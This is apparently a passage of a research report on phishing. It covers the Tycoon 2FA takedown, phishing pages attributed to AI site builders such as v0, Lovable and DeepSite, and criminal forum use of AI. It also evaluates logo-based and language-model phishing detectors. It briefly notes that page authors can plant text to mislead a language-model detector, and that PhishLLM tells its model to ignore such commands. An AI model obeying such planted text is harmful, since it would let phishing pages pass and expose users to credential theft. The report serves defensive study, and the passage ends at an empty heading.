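Okta's detections of Tycoon 2FA rose by 66% in the weeks after the takedown, and by April they were 29% below the pre-takedown level. The largest fall, 92%, came before anyone seized a domain. Customers had apparently been leaving Tycoon 2FA for months, or had stopped targeting Okta's clients, so the lower April figure may only reflect a decline that was already under way. Okta says the operation made a significant dent, but its own numbers support that weakly at best.

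If the 96,000 known victims were spread evenly between August 2023, when the service appeared, and the takedown, there were about 100 a day. Two days at a quarter of normal activity would then have spared about 150 people. A lasting fall of 29% would spare about 30 a day, and far more over a year, if the takedown caused the fall and the customers didn't move to another service.

Many Tycoon 2FA customers probably did move to device-code phishing. Okta found that recent device-code campaigns avoid analysis in the same ways as earlier Tycoon 2FA campaigns, and the security company Proofpoint found a trace of a Tycoon 2FA address in a device-code lure. The takedown may have sped up the move, but it can't have started it, because researchers were already documenting EvilTokens early in 2026. Phishing as a whole didn't decline either. APWG's count rose in the second quarter, though most of those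 attacks had nothing to do with Tycoon 2FA.

Seizing domains is a weak way to stop a phishing service because domains are easy to replace. The operation that registered 17,590 domains in eight hours could have replaced Tycoon 2FA's 330 in about nine minutes. Servers take slightly longer to replace. Before the takedown, most of the Tycoon 2FA activity that Okta detected came from three companies' networks. New infrastructure was appearing within two days, and Okta later saw the service on four new networks and only one of the original three. The operators still had their code and, presumably, their list of customers.

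Phishing pages are also easy to replace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* reports that the Outsider kit came back after a takedown with hundreds of new pages. One was a copied portal that asked for vehicle registration and phone numbers before sending people to a fake payment screen.

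## AI-built phishing pages found on the live web

Since early 2025, security companies have attributed many live phishing pages to AI site builders. Researchers can tell which brand a page imitates and which company hosts it, but they usually have to infer how it was made, because a fake login page looks much the same whether someone cloned the real one, bought a kit or had a model write it. The evidence ranges from little more than a web address in the weakest case to a record that includes the phishers' own requests to the builder in the best-documented one.

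### Vercel and v0

Vercel sells web hosting and also runs v0, which builds websites from text requests. Bordjiba and De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, reported that phishers had used v0 to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including an Okta customer. They didn't say how many pages there were or how they knew that v0 had written them. Okta's researchers made similar pages with v0 themselves, but this shows only that the tool could do it. The attribution is still probably right, because Vercel, which presumably had records of how the pages were made, worked with Okta and restricted access to the phishing pages. Bordjiba and De la Hoz separately listed phishing sites that used only Vercel's hosting, such as copies of Microsoft 365.

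*Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026), written for the email security company Cofense, describes later cases. Phishers posing as recruiters for Nike, Adidas, Ferrari and Louis Vuitton sent people to fake job or calendar pages and then to a fake Facebook or Google login. Others copied the Microsoft and Spotify sign-in pages. DeHarty says v0 made the recruitment pages but doesn't say how Cofense knew, and uses the name Vercel for both the hosting service and the page builder.

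Cofense's chart of growing abuse reflects the same confusion, since it tracks Vercel from 2022, before v0 came out. DeHarty also writes that unskilled phishers now have abilities that were once limited to advanced groups such as nation states. That is a large exaggeration, because ready-made login pages were on sale for $10 in 2024.

Plenty of phishing on Vercel involves no AI, as far as anyone has shown. Kaseya's *The Vercel incident and the phishing campaigns already hiding in plain sight* describes three campaigns that used Vercel as free hosting. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Kaseya's email filter blocked 6,283 messages from these campaigns, sent to about 2,030 organisations. In August 2026, Kaspersky (2026) counted more than 390,000 phishing attacks in twelve months that used Vercel, Netlify, GitHub Pages and similar cloud platforms.

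### Pages that lead to the fake login

Lovable, another AI site builder, also hosts the sites its users make. The email security company Proofpoint reports in *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* that it has detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable web addresses a month since February 2025. The number of sites must be smaller, because one site can have many addresses.

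In the largest campaign that Proofpoint describes, phishers sent hundreds of thousands of messages to more than 5,000 organisations in February 2025. The Lovable page showed a simple arithmetic CAPTCHA. Visitors who solved it went on to a fake Microsoft login page from Tycoon 2FA, the relay service that carried out the theft. The AI-built page did not copy a login page itself. Trend Micro has listed similar CAPTCHA pages on Lovable, Netlify and Vercel.

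A smaller campaign in June 2025, of nearly 3,500 messages, used a Lovable page that imitated the parcel company UPS and collected card details and the codes that banks send by text message. Other Lovable users could copy and rebrand the project behind the page, so it was in effect a free phishing kit until Lovable removed it. Another June campaign, of nearly 10,000 messages, used a Lovable page that imitated the cryptocurrency service Aave and sent visitors to a second fake site, probably to empty their digital wallets.

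Phishers have used Bubble, a tool for building apps without writing code, in the same way as the Lovable puzzle pages. Dedenok (2026), in *Bubble*, written for Kaspersky, found that the Bubble apps in phishing emails only redirected people to a fake Microsoft login page supplied by phishing platforms. The login page still mentioned Skype, which Microsoft has retired, so someone had probably reused an old template.

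Kaspersky's other case concerns EdgeOne Pages, a service from the Chinese company Tencent. In June 2026 Kaspersky (2026) reported more than 8,000 emails in 30 days that used the service to target company employees. The emails warned that a password was about to expire and linked to a plain form for a name, an email address and a password, with almost nothing else on the page, according to *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026). Kaspersky says that phishers generated such pages in minutes, but its only stated reason for crediting AI is that EdgeOne offers AI tools, and a person could write that form about as quickly.

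### DeepSite

The best and most recent evidence involves Hugging Face, which hosts small web apps as well as models. One of those apps, DeepSite, builds websites from text requests. Hunter Schwartz of Aikido Security found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face's hosting, 29 of them generated by DeepSite. *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the pages imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft and PayPal.

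*Reputation Radar #22* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the security company Reput.io, adds that the phishers' requests to DeepSite were available to read. Some asked the builder to hide the pages from search engines, which an honest designer is unlikely to want for a login page with another company's logo. The requests are evidence both that AI wrote the pages and that the people asking meant harm.

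The 13 other pages used the same hosting, so counting pages by address alone would have overstated the number of DeepSite pages by 45%. Phishers may have made some of the 13 with other models, but nobody has shown this.

Aikido reported the pages on 16 October 2026, and all were offline or paused by 29 October. The average attack in Oest and colleagues' study lasted 21 hours, so a takedown that took close to 13 days would have come too late for most victims.

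### How strong the evidence of AI use is

| Service | Scale reported | What the pages did | Evidence that AI made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | No count | Copied sign-in pages | Okta's word, and its own test of the tool |
| Lovable | Tens of thousands of addresses a month | Mostly led to other sites; some stole card details | Hosting on a service that builds sites from requests |
| Bubble | No count | Redirected to a fake Microsoft login | Hosting on an app builder that also works without AI |
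| EdgeOne | Over 8,000 emails in 30 days | Collected passwords in a plain form | Hosting on a platform with AI tools |
| DeepSite | 29 of 42 pages | Imitated brands | The phishers' requests to the builder |

Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that DoubleVerify, which checks online advertising, found more than 200 sites whose operators had left their AI prompts in the page code. The prompts make it hard to dispute that AI was used, but the sites were built to collect advertising money and were not login pages.

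Researchers more often judge by the style of the code. daily.dev's *AI assisted phishing campaign harvesting victim data* summarises a report from the security company Cyble about pages on EdgeOne that tricked people into sharing access to their cameras and contacts. Cyble suspected AI because the code had tidy comments and emoji. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) says only that a credential-phishing campaign "likely" used AI-written code to disguise itself. Such signs are weak evidence, because people write tidy comments too, and a phisher may copy a file that somebody else made with a model. Their absence is equally weak evidence, because a phisher can strip the comments from a page that a model reproduced from a screenshot, which may leave little to identify it.

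### The large counts

*VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025) reports the largest count. Between January and August 2025, Gen Digital, the company behind Norton antivirus software, blocked about 140,000 sites that it classed as AI-generated, or roughly 580 a day. Nearly half imitated login pages such as Microsoft's or Amazon's, and about a quarter involved cryptocurrency.

Rubín and colleagues looked at 40 site builders. Many of their examples were on general builders such as Webflow, Squarespace and Odoo, which were in use for years before adding AI features. In Lim and colleagues' data, which end in January 2024, 38.4% of phishing sites were already on web publishing services. Gen Digital's count therefore probably includes many pages that phishers assembled by hand from a builder's ordinary templates.

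Gen Digital also ran its own trial, using a site builder's free version to imitate TikTok, Coinbase and Binance. The researchers thought the imitations fairly convincing, but they were only designs and couldn't collect passwords. Proofpoint, by contrast, got fully functional phishing sites from Lovable with one or two requests. Both tests are from 2025, and site builders have changed their safeguards since.

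Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported that website generators made up about 40% of the AI services that phishers misused, followed by writing assistants at 30%. It did not publish the total number of cases. The pages hosted on writing assistants showed no clear sign of AI, and phishers were using those services as free hosting. Unit 42 found two AI-generated pages from May 2025, a coupon offer and a gift-card shop, both of which linked to separate sites that stole credentials. It called the pages rudimentary and doubted that they would fool most people.

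None of these numbers measures the share of phishing that AI now accounts for. To measure it, someone would have to take a random sample of phishing pages and establish what made each one, and nobody has published such a study. As a very rough estimate, Gen Digital would block about 212,000 sites in a year at 580 a day, and about 100,000 of them would imitate login pages. Interisle, a consulting firm that counts phishing, found 1.96 million attacks in the year to April 2025. The login pages would be about 5% of that if Gen Digital had classed every site correctly and its customers had encountered every such site. Neither is true, and one error raises the estimate while the other lowers it, so the real share in 2025 could have been 1% or 15%. It may be much higher now.

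The companies that publish these cases also sell protection against them. Okta's report recommends Okta's own passwordless login, and Gen Digital's recommends Norton. That doesn't make the cases false, and several reports include details that weaken their own headlines, such as Dedenok's finding that the Bubble app was only a redirect. But companies benefit from announcing that they found AI-built phishing and have little reason to write about pages made with old kits, so ordinary kits get little coverage even if they still supply most pages.

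### Kits with AI features

Phishing services have started to advertise AI as well. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes BlueKit, a subscription service that appeared on a prominent cybercrime forum in April 2026. By September its library had 176 variants covering 97 brands, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Booking.com. Customers run their campaigns from a single dashboard.

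BlueKit's operators advertise the pages as ready to deploy in one click. A customer who picks one from the library doesn't need an AI model. The operators may have used one to build it, but the library's size doesn't prove that they did, since YY Lai Yu, whose main selling point is local knowledge, offers more than twice as many templates. Malwarebytes stresses that BlueKit spares customers technical work, but phishing services already did that in 2021.

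Dedenok lists AI assistants that write phishing emails among the features phishing platforms now provide. Such an assistant raises *r*, the share of people who follow the link, but does not change the phishing page. It may well be worth more to a customer than a page generator, since page templates are plentiful and a persuasive message in good Japanese or German is harder to find.

### What criminals say on forums

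Companies that hunt for AI-built pages will find them. Hughes and colleagues at the Universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde instead studied whether criminals themselves think AI has changed their work. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels.

The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread with at least one matching post. After dropping those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they had 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. This total is inflated because "model" and "prompt" turn up in all sorts of conversations. A language model sorted the threads and put 97.3% of them under "other". It linked 2,603 to AI-assisted coding, but the researchers read those and found about one in five irrelevant. That leaves roughly 2,100 relevant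 threads in three years, plus any that the model missed.

Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely, including 600 drawn at random or by topic so that the model's choices wouldn't dominate. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random threads mattered because the model had selected long debates about coding and missed the more common uses of AI.

The main finding is that writing code was not what held cybercrime businesses back. Beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from a chatbot. People who could already program saved some time, mostly on looking up errors. One forum user pointed out that without basic programming knowledge you can't tell which part of the code has broken, or even ask the model to fix it. The beginners in Ji and colleagues' scenario, who can't tell whether a generated page records passwords, would have the same problem.

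AI made more difference in crimes that use text and images in bulk, such as romance scams, spam websites and fake social media accounts, but people reported that these still took a lot of manual work.

Phishing pages barely come up in the study by Hughes and colleagues. In the third quarter of 2025, one user warned that coding with AI erodes your skills, but said it could work for scams if you don't care about quality and "seems viable for phishing". Hughes and colleagues altered all quotations to protect the people who wrote them. The remark is one person's opinion, but it points to a gap in the study's argument. Forum users complained that AI-written code is hard to maintain, but a fake login page is short and may be gone within a day, so its maker can ignore that problem. Beginners could therefore gain more from AI in phishing than in writing malicious software, even though the page is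 a small part of what they need.

### What changed in 2026

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. If the additional 77,395 were all new, matching threads were appearing about four times as fast as before. This reflects how much people everywhere were talking about AI. For the closer reading, they used 575 threads, a much smaller sample than the first.

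From January 2026, many forum members began using Claude for coding, as the software industry did. They used it mainly for the ordinary programming that a criminal business needs, such as websites and scripts. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results without expertise. Complaints about unmaintainable projects increased, as did scams that offered cheap access to Claude and delivered nothing.

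AI help became normal but did not make people noticeably richer. Members announced finished projects, then complained that nobody would pay for them. Others reported falling prices for software work. People mostly used agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) for dull administration and bots. Hughes and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence up to mid-2026 of a major disruption to the "hacking" side of cybercrime, though they note that AI was used far more to produce convincing phishing emails and other routine material.

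The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups, and some sellers have moved to Telegram or Discord. A phisher who has found something that works also has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues respond that if AI were really useful, someone would be selling tools, guides or services based on it, as happened with earlier techniques.

That answer is convincing for malicious software but less so for site builders. Lovable allowed five free requests a day in 2025, and nobody can charge much for access to a service that is already free. The researchers saw this with bots that browse marketplaces. When forum members asked for one, others told them to use the ordinary commercial product. A phisher who builds a page on DeepSite would leave no trace on a forum.

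The forum study and the security companies' cases are therefore compatible. Thousands of people may be making pages with site builders while the phishing business changes little, because a free page replaces one that cost $10 or nothing.

### Whether phishing has increased

A large increase in phishing from AI-built pages might show up in the totals. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) reports that attacks rose by 182% from 2021, reaching 1.96 million in the year to April 2025, an average increase of about 30% a year. Most of that growth came before the site-builder cases, since Proofpoint's monthly figures start in February 2025.

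Interisle attributes the growth to how easily criminals get addresses and hosting. Phishers used over 1.5 million domain names that year, 38% more than the year before, and had registered 77% of them for the purpose. They got 37% through services that sell names in bulk. Much of the rest of the growth came from a single scam, the fake notice of an unpaid road toll. In a sample of 37,000 domain names from that scam, 65% came from one Chinese registrar. Toll scammers imitate a few dozen road authorities at most, so they need very few page designs even though they need a great many addresses.

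APWG's phishing counts were fairly flat over the period when phishers were certainly using site builders. The total for the second quarter of 2026 was the highest since the third quarter of 2025, which implies that the earlier quarter was higher. June 2026 had 425,808 attacks, the most in any month since April 2023. April 2023 had 597,789, when models that turn pictures into code were of little practical use.

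The monthly figures also change too sharply for a gradual cause like better models. Attacks rose by 34% between May and June, and the number of separate email campaigns reported more than doubled. A few big operations or a change in reporting could cause such jumps. Campaign reports fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951, while the number of attacks changed by only 10% between the last two quarters. Blocked forwarding of emails to APWG may account for some of this.

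In the same months, device-code and text-message phishing both grew, and Microsoft and its partners disrupted Tycoon 2FA in March. Nobody could tell from national or global totals how much of any change was due to AI. A flat total doesn't prove that AI had no effect, because phishing might otherwise have fallen.

### How the cost theory's predictions are doing

The evidence leans slightly towards more little-known brands being attacked. The number of brands in APWG's reports rose 18% between April and June 2026, from 467 to 552, but attacks rose 31%, and more reports will always turn up more brands. Crane Authentication, an APWG member, says many organisations are being phished for the first time, particularly in telecoms. It attributes this to the value of telecom accounts, which can include email, and doesn't mention cheap pages. Netcraft, which takes down fake sites, considers the precision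 of AI-built pages the most worrying change, and thinks phishers are using them against narrower targets than the big consumer brands.

The published cases don't fit that picture well. They mostly involve Microsoft, PayPal, Amazon, Spotify and the large cryptocurrency exchanges, for which kits already existed, though security companies may prefer to name brands that readers know. The DeepSite pages averaged only one and a half per brand, and a list of the 26 less prominent names would be a better test than anything published so far.

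AI may let phishers replace pages slightly faster after takedowns, with less code shared between the old and new pages. DeHarty says that phishers can easily rebuild a page that Vercel removes, but doesn't say how long this takes, and nobody has compared the code of successive pages. The UPS case suggests that the pages may vary less than expected, because a project that anyone can copy and rebrand would produce pages as alike as those from a kit.

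The idea that AI makes static kits cheaper remains untested. In 2026, forum members reported falling prices for programming work, not for kits. Their reports still suggest that AI lowers the price of things it can make, and a simple login page ought to be one of them.

Relay phishers can use AI site builders, though not for making accurate copies of login pages. In the largest campaign Proofpoint reported, phishers used Lovable to make the harmless-looking page in front of the relay. The theory's prediction of little change where relay phishing dominates was therefore partly wrong, because it assumed that a relay leaves nothing for a page generator to do.

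Attacks on webmail and online software accounts made up 20% of the phishing that Crane saw in the first quarter of 2026 and 29.1% in the second. If those shares applied to APWG's totals, attacks on these accounts rose by about 60%, from 194,000 to 311,000, while all phishing rose by 10%. Many of these accounts need a second login step, so a copied page isn't enough to get into them, and cheap copying is unlikely to be the main cause of the growth.

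**Cheaper stolen logins, with losses rising more slowly.** None of the recent counts includes the price of a login. According to APWG, criminals committing business email fraud asked for an average of $61,732 per attempted wire transfer in the second quarter of 2026, up 45%, but APWG doesn't say how many victims paid.

The forums offer some support for the idea behind these predictions, that easier entry leaves the average criminal no better off. In the 2026 threads, coding with AI had become so standard that it gave nobody an advantage, and members discussing their finances mentioned supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work. Herley and Florêncio's model predicts roughly this situation for the average phisher, though the members were talking about fraud of all kinds, and those doing well would have had less reason to post.

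## Detecting pages that impersonate a brand

A copied page earns a phisher nothing if a browser or mail filter blocks it before anyone types a password. Many filters rely on blocklists of reported addresses, but these lists can't protect the first visitors to a new page. In the attacks that Oest and colleagues observed, security companies took about nine hours on average to detect a page. Site builders let phishers put up new pages at almost no cost, so blocklists will continue to be out of date.

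A fake PayPal page has to look like PayPal's, but it can't use PayPal's web address. Reference-based detectors look for that mismatch, so they can catch a page that nobody has reported.

### From screenshot to alarm

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics*, describe how these detectors work. One of the best known is Phishpedia, published in 2021, which goes by logos. It works in four steps:

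1. The software opens the page and takes a screenshot. A picture is more reliable than the page's code, which a phisher can change without changing how the page looks.
2. An image model finds the logo in the screenshot.
3. A second model compares that logo with a stored list of brands' logos and gives each pair a similarity score. If no score reaches a set cut-off, the detector treats the page as harmless.
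4. If a logo matches, the detector looks up the domain names that belong to the brand. If the page's address isn't among them, it raises an alarm and names the brand.

Naming the brand gives the user a reason for the warning, which a detector that only outputs a risk score can't do.

Other detectors compare whole screenshots instead of logos. One of them, VisualPhishNet, matched PayPal's login page to AT&T's with high confidence because their layouts are similar. It also failed to match PayPal's real page to a fake one with a different layout.

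### What later systems added

Phishpedia can mistake legitimate pages for fakes when they show other companies' logos. It flagged one harmless page as a fake Instagram page because of a logo in the corner. This is a common problem because many shops and newspapers have buttons for logging in with Google or sharing on Facebook.

PhishIntention, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, also checks whether the page asks for credentials. It maps the logo, text boxes and buttons on the screenshot, and a classifier uses the map to recognise such a request. If it finds no such request, PhishIntention clicks the links and buttons most likely to lead to a login form and examines the pages behind them. It raises an alarm only if it finds a known brand, an address that doesn't belong to that brand and a request for credentials.

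Liu and colleagues ran PhishIntention and Phishpedia on the live web for two months. PhishIntention found 1,942 phishing pages and raised 139 false alarms, while Phishpedia found 2,071 and raised 1,033. About 93% of PhishIntention's alarms were correct, compared with 67% of Phishpedia's, and it found only 6% fewer phishing pages.

The credential check misses few phishing pages if nearly all of them contain a login form or link to one. Liu and colleagues found that 97% of the 29,496 pages in an older collection did. In a 2024 collection, described below, only half of the pages had a login form.

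Both detectors still depend on their lists of brands. Knowledge expansion means growing these lists automatically. When DynaPhish, an add-on for reference-based detectors, encounters an unfamiliar brand, it searches Google and adds what it finds. KnowPhish builds its list in advance. According to the 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, KnowPhish uses Wikidata, a public database of facts, to identify companies in industries that phishers are likely to imitate, then collects their logos, alternative names and domain names. It also uses a language model to look for the brand in the page's text, which could help when the logo is missing.

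Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms* that a longer list of brand logos takes more work to keep current, makes each page slower to check, and includes more logos that look alike.

PhishLLM identifies the brand a page shows without using a list of brands. Software describes the logo in words and reads any text in it, and a language model names the brand's domain. For example, the model outputs t-mobile.com for "a white letter t on a pink background" and the text "t". Because language models sometimes invent things, PhishLLM then checks that the domain is live and that an image search for its logo returns a match. A language model also uses the page's text to judge whether the page asks for credentials.

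In a field study, PhishLLM found 1,340 phishing pages that nobody had reported, while the two older detectors found 178 and 107. It found nearly twice as many as PhishIntention with DynaPhish added, and took about half as long as DynaPhish.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Phishing Webpage Detection and Identification*, used language models in two phases. In the first, a model names the brand from a screenshot, selected parts of the page's code, or both. In the second, a model judges whether the page's address fits that brand.

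The second phase is difficult because companies change their names, as Facebook did when it became Meta, and one service can have two addresses, such as x.com and twitter.com. A page may also display a product's name, such as Outlook, instead of the company's. A fixed table of brands and domains handles these cases badly, but a model trained on much of the web can probably recognize most of them.

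Using a language model creates a new weakness, because the page's author can include text meant to mislead the model. PhishLLM instructs its model to ignore any commands in the page's text, but this is unlikely to be a complete defence.

### How the detectors do on real phishing pages

Detectors usually score best in the papers that introduce them. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested six detectors on 451,514 phishing pages reported to APWG between July 2021 and July 2023. They gave every detector the same list of 277 brands, which included 110 of the 270 brands that the pages imitated. To measure false alarms, they used 25 monthly snapshots of each of 100 popular websites.

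| Detector | What it compares | Phishing pages flagged, listed brands only | Phishing pages flagged, all brands | Genuine pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logos | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | Logos | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishIntention | Logos, plus a credential check | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| PhishZoo | Logos and keywords | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshots | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
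| EMD | Screenshots | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo also flagged almost every genuine page, so its detection rate is not evidence that it can tell phishing pages from genuine ones. It named the right brand on only a third of the phishing pages.

Phishpedia's detection rate fell by 17.5 percentage points when the test included brands missing from its list. It still flagged about 31% of the pages imitating those brands, presumably because it matched their logos to those of listed brands. Flagging these pages was correct, but the warnings would name the wrong company.

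Ji and colleagues added 103 logo images to the original 3,064 on Phishpedia's list, mostly newer or older versions of logos already there, and its detection rate for listed brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. Of 1,000 pages they examined that Phishpedia had missed, 19% had an outdated logo. A defender therefore has to keep old logos as well as add new ones, since kits cloned from old pages stay in use.

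DynaPhish was too slow and expensive for the full test, so it was run on only 4,190 pages, one for each distinct design. It caught 22% of them, compared with 49% for PhishIntention and 57% for Phishpedia. One of its filters, which looks for certain words in the titles of search results, had thrown out 44% of the pages. But in the PhishLLM field study, adding DynaPhish multiplied the number of pages that PhishIntention found. The PhishLLM team also created DynaPhish and may have tuned it better, but the disagreement shows how much a detector's results depend on who sets it up and which pages it is tested on.

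Ji and colleagues also measured how altering the logos on copied pages at lookalike addresses affected detection. Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of the unaltered pages, 53.0% after visible changes and 58.8% after barely noticeable ones. PhishIntention's rate fell from 23.9% to 18.6% and 21.0%, respectively. Its initial rate may have been so low because some of the test pages were company home pages, which often have no login form. These drops are moderate, and smaller than the gap between Phishpedia's detection rates for listed and unlisted brands.

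### Language models as detectors

Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, compared language models with older detectors on 19,131 phishing pages from January to September 2024, which imitated 253 brands. When asked only to name the brand, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most accurate, at 94.59%, using a screenshot and the page's address. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 93.95% and the best open-weight model, Qwen, reached 91.97%, both from the screenshot alone.

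What the models saw made more difference than which model it was. These are Gemini's best results for each kind of input:

| Input | Brand named correctly |
|---|---|
| Screenshot and address | 94.6% |
| Screenshot | 94.5% |
| Logo alone | 83.8% |
| Selected parts of the HTML | 71.9% |
| Address alone | 30.2% |

Detection scored more than ten points higher with the screenshot than with the logo alone, so the wording and layout around the logo must help a great deal. The rest of the page matters most for the roughly 11% of pages that had no logo.

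The last row shows that Gemini could guess the brand from a hint in the address in about 30% of cases. A system that uses a language model to judge whether an address fits a brand, as the two-phase system does, might therefore accept such an address as the company's own. Checking against a list of real domains avoids that mistake where a list exists.

Ji and Kim gave language models each page's screenshot, address and HTML together, and tested for false alarms on 243 genuine websites. GPT-4.1 caught 93.9% of the phishing pages and Gemini 90.5%. Phishpedia caught 43.2% and PhishIntention 31.8%, even after the researchers added 190 brands to the tools' lists. But GPT-4.1 flagged 2.9% of the genuine sites and was unsure about another 22.2%, while Gemini flagged 6.2%. The language models tended to suspect genuine sites that asked for personal data.

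Phishpedia did much worse here than in the test on 451,514 pages, partly because the cut-off for its similarity score was higher, at 0.87 instead of 0.83. Of the phishing pages it missed, 96% scored below the cut-off. A higher cut-off misses more phishing but raises fewer false alarms, and Phishpedia's false alarm rate was lower, at 1.2% instead of 16.2%. The 2024 pages were also more varied, with at most three pages of each design.

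The instructions given to a model also affect how well it detects phishing. Bhargude, Gonehal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection*, gave GPT-4o eight worked examples and raised its F1 score, which combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that are right, from 0.91 to 0.93. Telling the model to label an address as phishing when in doubt raised its accuracy at judging addresses from 81% to 91%. That rule works well in a test where nearly half the pages are phishing, but in a browser, where very few are, it would raise far too many false alarms.

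### Why most alarms can be false

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common phishing is among the pages that a detector checks. If *p* is the share of pages that are phishing, *d* the share of phishing pages that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine pages that it wrongly flags, then:

*share of alarms that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Suppose one visit in 10,000 leads to a phishing page, and a detector catches 90% of phishing pages but wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine ones. In a million visits, 100 are to phishing pages, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 genuine visits. Only about 8% of its alarms, 90 out of roughly 1,090, are correct.

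Catching more phishing pages would barely improve the share of warnings that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100 phishing pages, only 9% of its warnings would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 47%. Users who see eleven false warnings for every real one will learn to click through them.

The same formula gives much worse figures for ordinary browsing when applied to the rates Ji and Kim measured. The last column assumes that one page in ten is phishing, as might be true of links in emails that employees have reported as suspicious.

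| Detector | Phishing caught | Genuine sites flagged | Alarms right, 1 in 10,000 | Alarms right, 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 0.1% | 8% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 62% |
| Phishpedia | 43.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 80% |
| PhishIntention | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 90% |

The false alarm rates are rough because PhishIntention's is based on one mistake and GPT-4.1's on seven. A test with 243 genuine sites is too small to establish a rate of 0.1%, since a detector with that rate would usually make no mistakes. PhishIntention made no mistakes on a set of 2,500 genuine pages, but those pages came from only 100 websites, so its real rate could still be as high as 3%.

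Real systems avoid much of the problem by not checking every page. Most visits go to a small number of popular sites, which a browser can skip. The high precision in PhishIntention's field study is probably also partly due to the mix of pages checked, because researchers looking for new phishing pages encounter them more often than ordinary users do.

Detectors also differ in speed and running cost. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026), which proposes a detector that needs no brand list, argues that reference-based detectors are hard to run in real time because of the computing and outside services they need. In Ji and Kim's tests, GPT-4.1 took more than five seconds a page, and Phishpedia took just over one. At $2 per million tokens, reading 4,000 tokens of HTML with GPT-4.1 costs 0.8 cents, or $8,000 for a million pages, not counting the screenshot. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a million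 pages would cost $400. A sensible arrangement is to use a cheap filter to pick out suspicious pages and a language model to examine only those.

### How detectors do on AI-made pages

In PhishGen, Ji and colleagues ran Phishpedia's logo matching on the pages their 14 models generated and on the 64 real kits. It flagged 15.5% of the generated pages and 53.1% of the kits. The rates by brand below leave out the second round of requests to the uncensored models.

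| Brand | Generated pages flagged | Kits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 33% | 14 of 26 |
| Amazon | 16% | 6 of 13 |
| PayPal | 11% | 5 of 6 |
| Wells Fargo | 11% | 9 of 19 |

A detector that starts from the logo can't match a page that doesn't have one. Most of the generated pages had the brand's name in text but no recognisable logo, so the matching failed at the second or third step and Phishpedia classified them as harmless. A person can still connect such a page to the brand by reading text like "Log in to PayPal" above two boxes.

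Missing logos explain only some of Phishpedia's failures. Google's image recognition software found a PayPal logo in 1,421 of the generated PayPal pages, but Phishpedia flagged only 648. Phishpedia therefore missed more than half of the pages with a recognisable logo, probably because the redrawn logos weren't close enough to the originals.

Detection rates also varied widely between models. Phishpedia flagged 67% of GPT-4.1's pages, a higher rate than for the kits, but only 6% of GPT-5's, which were mostly unbranded. The rate was 36% for the commercial models together, 11% for the open-source ones and 3% for the uncensored ones. Phishpedia flagged 26% to 31% of the pages made from a screenshot, which people had rated as closer copies, and 5% to 15% of the rest.

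The best copies in the study were therefore the most exposed to this kind of detector. That is reassuring about models that can reproduce a logo, but much less so about plain pages with a company's name on them, which may be good enough to fool someone who already believes the email. If phishers switch from kits to models, a defence that relies on logos alone will catch less.

Ji and colleagues propose combining several signals:

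- **Brand names beside a login or payment form.** Models reproduce names reliably, so this would catch many pages that have no logo.
- **Styling that neglects fonts.** The generated forms set spacing and borders but often left out fonts and line heights, which all four genuine login pages specified.
- **Finer visual checks,** such as comparing logo files and fonts with the brand's own.
- **Training on pages from many models,** so that a detector doesn't learn the habits of just one.

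The researchers have not built or tested a detector that uses these signals. The brand-name signal is the most promising because it concerns impersonation itself. It would also need a check of the page's address and some way to recognise a "sign in with Google" button on an honest site. The styling signal is weaker, partly because four genuine pages are a tiny sample. Honest developers also use the same models, so unusual styling may show that AI wrote a page without showing that the page is malicious.

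A language model that reads the whole screenshot already uses the first signal. Ji and Kim found that models identify the brand better from a screenshot than from a logo, which suggests that such a detector would lose less accuracy on pages without logos. Nobody seems to have tested language-model detectors on a large set of AI-generated phishing pages and published the results, though such a test would be fairly cheap to run.

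### Pages on shared hosting

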